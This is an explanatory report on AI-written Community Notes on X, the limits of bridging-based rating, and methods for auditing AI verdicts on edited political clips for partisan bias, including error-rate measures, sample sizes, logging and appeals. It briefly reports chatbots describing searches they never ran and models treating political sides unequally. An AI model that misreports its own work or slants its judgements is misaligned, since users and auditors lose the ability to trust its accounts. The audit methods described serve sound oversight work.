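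The Community Writer follows the same rules as outside writers. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, the two Grok models draft notes for those posts, and several other models reject weak drafts. Much of this system learns from contributors' ratings. CN Grok's extra training drew on what people had found helpful, and another model learned to predict whether a draft would reach helpful status.

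One check is designed for miscaptioned footage. If a draft describes a video as out of context, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, and the source must contain an exact match. A draft placing the fire in Porto would need to link to the same footage, and a report of a different Porto fire would not be enough. A check like this should have stopped the "No Kings" draft, but it would help less with the clinic speech, because a screenshot of the full recording does not show what the mayor said next.

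Once a submitted note has at least three ratings, another model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. The model accounts for the raters' viewpoints. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, but it could remove an accurate note because its first few raters disliked it.

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became public, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts that received a helpful note, 42% had no human draft and 30% had no AI draft. AI writers have therefore added coverage, and people still draft notes for many posts that AI writers do not cover.

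### What human feedback changes

In February 2026 X began letting contributors suggest changes to notes drafted by Grok. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these "collaborative" notes on 10,600 posts, up to early May. Some suggestions supplied information that a model judging footage tends to lack. One contributor pointed out that a video of people dancing on a train was from 2024, not 2026, and another described what a woman had said in the full version of a clip.

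About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim in the draft. Another 21% concerned policy, often just saying that the post needed no note. Grok used 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized its sources, but only 1.2% of those that offered personal opinions.

After revision with the feedback, the final versions scored significantly higher on the note intercept than the first drafts, and notes that went through more revisions improved more. Suggestions that challenged a claim were among those linked to the largest gains, while suggestions from people with strongly partisan rating histories were linked to smaller ones. These last two findings are tentative because they rest on only 285 revisions.

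Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. A shortage of raters is one likely reason. The typical collaborative note attracted five raters across all its versions, and only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% of them had no other note. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward so that each revision does not start with none.

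### Whether bridging rewards truth

The bridging formula measures whether people accept a note, after adjusting for their viewpoints, not whether the note is true. A false note that both sides believe can therefore score as well as a true one. In Li and Bakker's test, raters chose tags that credited the AI notes with better sources and less biased language, but they tagged AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often. A model trained to earn high ratings could improve its tone and its choice of links without becoming more accurate.

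Bridging also leaves many disputed posts without a note. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes written in the three days before that year's US election reached helpful status. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in 13 countries that found too little moderation of polarising posts around elections.

Their own study suggests that the single viewpoint scale is part of the problem. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on this second scale and 11.7% of those with the most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a note that cited the fire service to place the warehouse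 in Porto could go unpublished because some raters, whatever their party, distrust officials.

Organised groups can also hide a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost that status within about a day.

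The designers reply that a correction must be both informative and acceptable to readers, who may ignore an accurate note that sounds combative. Wojcik and colleagues tested the two qualities separately. They randomly chose which Twitter users saw a note with a misleading post, then asked whether people agreed with the post's claims. Notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement about as much as professional fact checks had in other large studies. Miller and colleagues also cite a study of notes about Covid vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate.

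This is good evidence against the fear that bridging will fill X with popular falsehoods, at least on subjects with plenty of reliable sources. It does not resolve the complaint about disputed clips, because a study of published notes cannot show how many accurate ones never appeared. Bridging seems to produce few false alarms but many misses.

A developer can limit the damage by training a model's wording of corrections on ratings, and its conclusions on recordings and other evidence. The predicted rating of a draft about the clinic speech would count only if the draft matched the full transcript. Training would favour Note B over Note A without rewarding a popular note that was false. If no wording persuaded both sides, the note would stay hidden, but a chatbot with the same verdict could still give the missing sentence to anyone who asked.

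## Auditing the judgements for error and political bias

A model trained in any of these ways could still treat the parties differently. To check for this, an auditor has to show the model equally misleading clips from both parties and compare how it labels them. Counting its labels would not reveal bias, because a fair model and a biased one can both flag 200 clips from one party and 125 from the other, as in the earlier example.

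### Matched pairs of clips

Suppose a councillor from the party that opposes the mayor says, "We will scrap the Eastfield bus. We will do it only once the tram is running." An auditor can cut this speech after its first sentence, as someone did with the clinic speech, so that both clips lose the same kind of qualification, and then give them the same kind of caption. If the system catches the clinic cut but passes the bus cut, that could be chance, but the same pattern across hundreds of such pairs would mean that it protects one party's speakers better than the other's.

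The same cut can do more damage to one speech than to another, since people may care more about a clinic than a bus. The auditor therefore needs a panel with equal numbers from each party and some members from neither. The panel reads each speech with and without the cut and rates from 0 to 10 how far the cut changes the meaning. The auditor keeps a pair of speeches only if their average ratings are within, say, one point of each other, both across the whole panel and among each party's raters. Removing names and parties from the transcripts would help, although raters will sometimes guess who is speaking.

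Each pair also needs honest versions with harmless cuts, so that a system can't get a perfect score by flagging everything.

The auditor also has to define "side". If a Republican posts a clip that unfairly makes a Democrat look bad, flagging it protects the Democrat and penalises the Republican. An audit should record the party of both the speaker and the poster, because a system could treat the two parties' speakers fairly but not their posters, or the reverse.

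### Why swapping the names is not enough

An auditor can often test written answers for political bias by changing "Democrat" to "Republican" in the question and comparing the results, but this swap doesn't work for footage of well-known people. If the auditor captions a video of Trump as a video of Biden, the system can detect the false caption, and the correct verdict changes too. Using AI to replace the face and voice would make the footage fabricated. Leaving out the name doesn't hide the speaker either, because the model may recognise the face, and a search for the words will find the original speech.

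The auditor can, however, swap the name of the account that posted the clip, giving the system the same video and caption once from a Republican's account and once from a Democrat's. Because the evidence about the footage is identical, a consistent difference in the verdicts would strongly suggest bias. Only the matched speeches, though, can detect a system that is harsher on one party's speakers no matter who posted the clip.

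### Five measures for each side

| Measure | How to calculate it for one side |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Honest clips flagged, divided by all honest clips |
| Miss rate | Misleading clips passed as honest, divided by all misleading clips |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Honest clips flagged, divided by all clips flagged |
| Calibration | Among clips given, for example, an 80% chance of being misleading, the share that really are |
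| Abstention rate | Clips without a verdict, divided by all clips |

Abstentions can hide unequal treatment. Suppose each political side has 100 misleading clips. The system catches 60 of side A's, misses 10 and abstains on 30. It catches 85 of side B's, misses 10 and abstains on 5. Both miss rates are 10%, but viewers get warnings about 25 fewer of side A's clips.

These measures can't all be equal when one side posts misleading clips more often. Suppose 200 of side A's 1,000 clips mislead, compared with 125 of side B's 1,000. A system gives every clip either an 80% or a 5% chance of being misleading, and flags those at 80%. Its probabilities are exactly right for both sides.

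| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Given 80% and flagged | 200 clips, 160 misleading | 100 clips, 80 misleading |
| Given 5% and passed | 800 clips, 40 misleading | 900 clips, 45 misleading |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 40 of 800, or 5.0% | 20 of 875, or 2.3% |
| Miss rate | 40 of 200, or 20% | 45 of 125, or 36% |

A flag is equally reliable for both sides, yet an honest clip from side A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from side B. This conflict follows from the formula given earlier for the share of flags that are wrong. If the two sides post misleading clips at different rates, and the system has the same false-alarm rate and catch rate for both, then that share must differ between them unless the system never raises a false alarm.

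The same conflict arose in 2016 over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

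For clips, an auditor should prioritize the false-alarm and miss rates. A person who posts an honest clip should face the same risk of a label regardless of what their political allies post. The matched-pair test also avoids the conflict because it is built so that half of each side's clips mislead. A gap in any of the measures on that test therefore can't be due to one side posting more misleading material.

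### How many clips an audit needs

Suppose a system's false-alarm rate is 10% for one side and 15% for the other. The number of honest clips needed from each side to detect this is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two rates were equal, the audit would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. With only 100 clips per side, an audit would detect the gap about one time in five. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from a rate of 12% would take about 3,800 clips per side.

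Measuring the miss rate requires 680 misleading clips from each political side, and these are harder to find than accurate ones. If one post in ten misleads, an auditor would have to check about 6,800 random posts from each side. Creating misleading edits for the test takes less work, but the results may not carry over to the edits people actually post.

Pairing can reduce the number of clips needed. Suppose the system judges 300 pairs of honest clips. It flags both clips in 20 pairs, only side A's in 25, only side B's in 10, and neither in 245. The false-alarm rates are again 15% and 10%. In the 35 pairs where only one clip was flagged, a fair system would be equally likely to flag either side's. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the auditor ignored the pairing and compared two groups of 300, the difference would not be statistically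 significant.

### Repeats, new clips and logs

Models can change their answers when a question is reworded, so an auditor should submit each clip several times, with neutral, trusting and suspicious questions. The hints in the DeceptionDecoded test changed many verdicts. If suspicious wording changes the verdict more often for one party's clips, users could easily exploit that. Repeated answers don't increase the sample size, so three answers about each of 230 clips still count as a sample of 230.

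Some clips should be newer than the model's training data, since models do worse on claims that couldn't have been in it. An auditor should also keep clips of the same event together. Wang and colleagues did this when they split their images into training and test sets, so that a model wasn't tested on events it had been trained on.

Auditors should also compare what evidence the system accepts as sufficient for each side. It might clear the mayor only after finding the full recording, but clear the councillor on the basis of a supporter's post. Both verdicts could be right even though the system held the mayor to a stricter standard.

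To check this, an outsider needs a log with enough detail to reconstruct the verdict:

- the clip, caption and question as the system received them
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the platform's rule
- every search, with saved copies of the pages it returned
- the transcript comparison, the separate scores and the threshold for a warning
- any change a person made to the verdict

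The software around the chatbot should write this log, because a chatbot can describe searches it never ran. The version numbers matter because these systems change constantly. To measure X's Community Writer, Miller and colleagues paused updates to its code, models and settings from 2 to 29 June 2026. Logs can contain private material, so a platform may have to give auditors restricted access instead of publishing everything.

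### What OpenAI and Anthropic have tested

Both companies have published tests of political bias, but neither includes edited footage. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 written questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the answers for five faults:

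- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's test scores political bias from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of bias, but most of those conversations weren't about politics. The test covers text answers and leaves out web search, which a system judging clips relies on heavily.

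Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of written requests on 150 topics, including pairs that ask for persuasive essays for opposing policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers as well as those of other models, but Anthropic released the requests and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

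GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time when they graded the same answers. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time, but the models' greater consistency doesn't make them better judges. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. The two models differed most on Llama 4.

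Anthropic has continued to use the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to treat one side more fully or to add disclaimers to only one side's essay. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 98.3% without Anthropic's standard chat instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

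In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is run by software, found no published number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error. It ran its own test on two of the models, which were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A model with a perfect score on 36 pairs could still have a true failure rate of about 8%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

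A high score for writing balanced essays is weak evidence that a model will judge clips fairly. If someone asks whether the pension clip is misleading, arguing equally for both answers would be wrong. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties and still search harder for evidence against one of them.

Outside tests have had different results, at least for Grok. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender.

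In October 2026 the research group Convovo had GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 search the web and recommend a candidate in each of 479 US races, three times per race. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. Convovo published every answer, refusal and search source, so outsiders can check its counts.

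Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test used a developer connection and doesn't reflect ChatGPT. The objection has some force because the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Such requests are also rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The sources Grok found are more relevant to footage. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. A system that searched for a clip's context this way could reach a slanted verdict even if it read every page fairly.

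### Who could carry out an audit

Outside researchers can run matched pairs through any system they can access, as long as they test the product the public sees. They can't measure the system's errors on real posts without data from the platform. Anthropic is working with three outside organisations on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. A company that invites its reviewers can limit what they see, so a review like this can't replace one the company doesn't control.

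The European Union's Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can make them explain how their algorithms work and were tested. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to elections and public debate. A chatbot that isn't part of a large platform falls under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

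The Act doesn't require equal error rates for political parties, so a regulator would have to treat biased labelling as one of those broader risks. Researchers who have a right to data also may still not get it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

X's Community Notes is the best existing model for an open audit. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can recalculate which notes should appear. The code for the Community Writer is also public, and it lists the accounts that X uses to run the program. A researcher could use that list to compare how X's own AI, other AI writers and human volunteers treat posts from each party. Someone would still have to check the clips, because high ratings don't prove that a note is true.

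### Appeals against a wrong label

Audits find patterns of error, but a person whose video is wrongly labelled also needs a way to get the label removed. Suppose someone films a real warehouse fire in Marseille, and the system labels the video as old footage from Porto. The notice explaining the label should name and link to the Porto video that the system matched. The person could then reply with the original file or another view of the street.

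Someone who had no part in the first decision should review the appeal, preferably without seeing the poster's name or politics. If the label was wrong, the platform should also remove it from copies of the video and notify people who saw it. A chatbot needs access to the same record, or it may repeat the error in its next reply, as Grok did with the photograph of Mariam Dawwas.

People who appear in clips also need a way to appeal. The mayor might want a correction on a clinic clip that someone else posted and the system judged honest.

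The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users at least six months to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or reduce its reach, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can then go to a certified outside body, but its decision isn't binding. These rules probably don't cover a label that doesn't affect a post's reach, or a chatbot's mistaken reply.

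Platforms should publish appeal results by party, but these can't replace an audit. One party's supporters may appeal more often because they trust the process more, or because politicians encourage them to. Auditors also need to check a random sample of the labels that nobody challenged.

### Whether the panel may be biased

The matched-pair test depends on the panel's judgement of how far each cut changes the meaning. If the panel exaggerates the changes to side A's speeches, it will match mild cuts of those speeches with more serious cuts of side B's. A fair system will then catch more of the cuts to side B's speeches, and the auditors will wrongly conclude that it favours side B.

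A panel with equal numbers from each party can still make biased or mistaken judgements. People who volunteer to rate political speeches are unusual, and members of both parties may share a mistaken assumption. The panel could also be evenly split by party but consist mostly of people who trust institutions, and the divide between people who trust institutions and people who don't affects which community notes succeed.

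A politically mixed panel will not necessarily split along party lines. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how AI models discussed contentious issues. Their agreement is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint than the same judgement from Republicans alone, though it doesn't prove that the models were biased.

An auditor can also limit the panel to judging how much an omission matters, since the recordings show which words are missing. The auditor should publish the ratings, then repeat the analysis with each party's raters alone and with a second panel. If the system treats side A worse whichever ratings the auditor uses, panel bias is an unlikely explanation. If the gap appears only with side A's raters, the auditor should report both results without concluding whether the system or the panel is biased.
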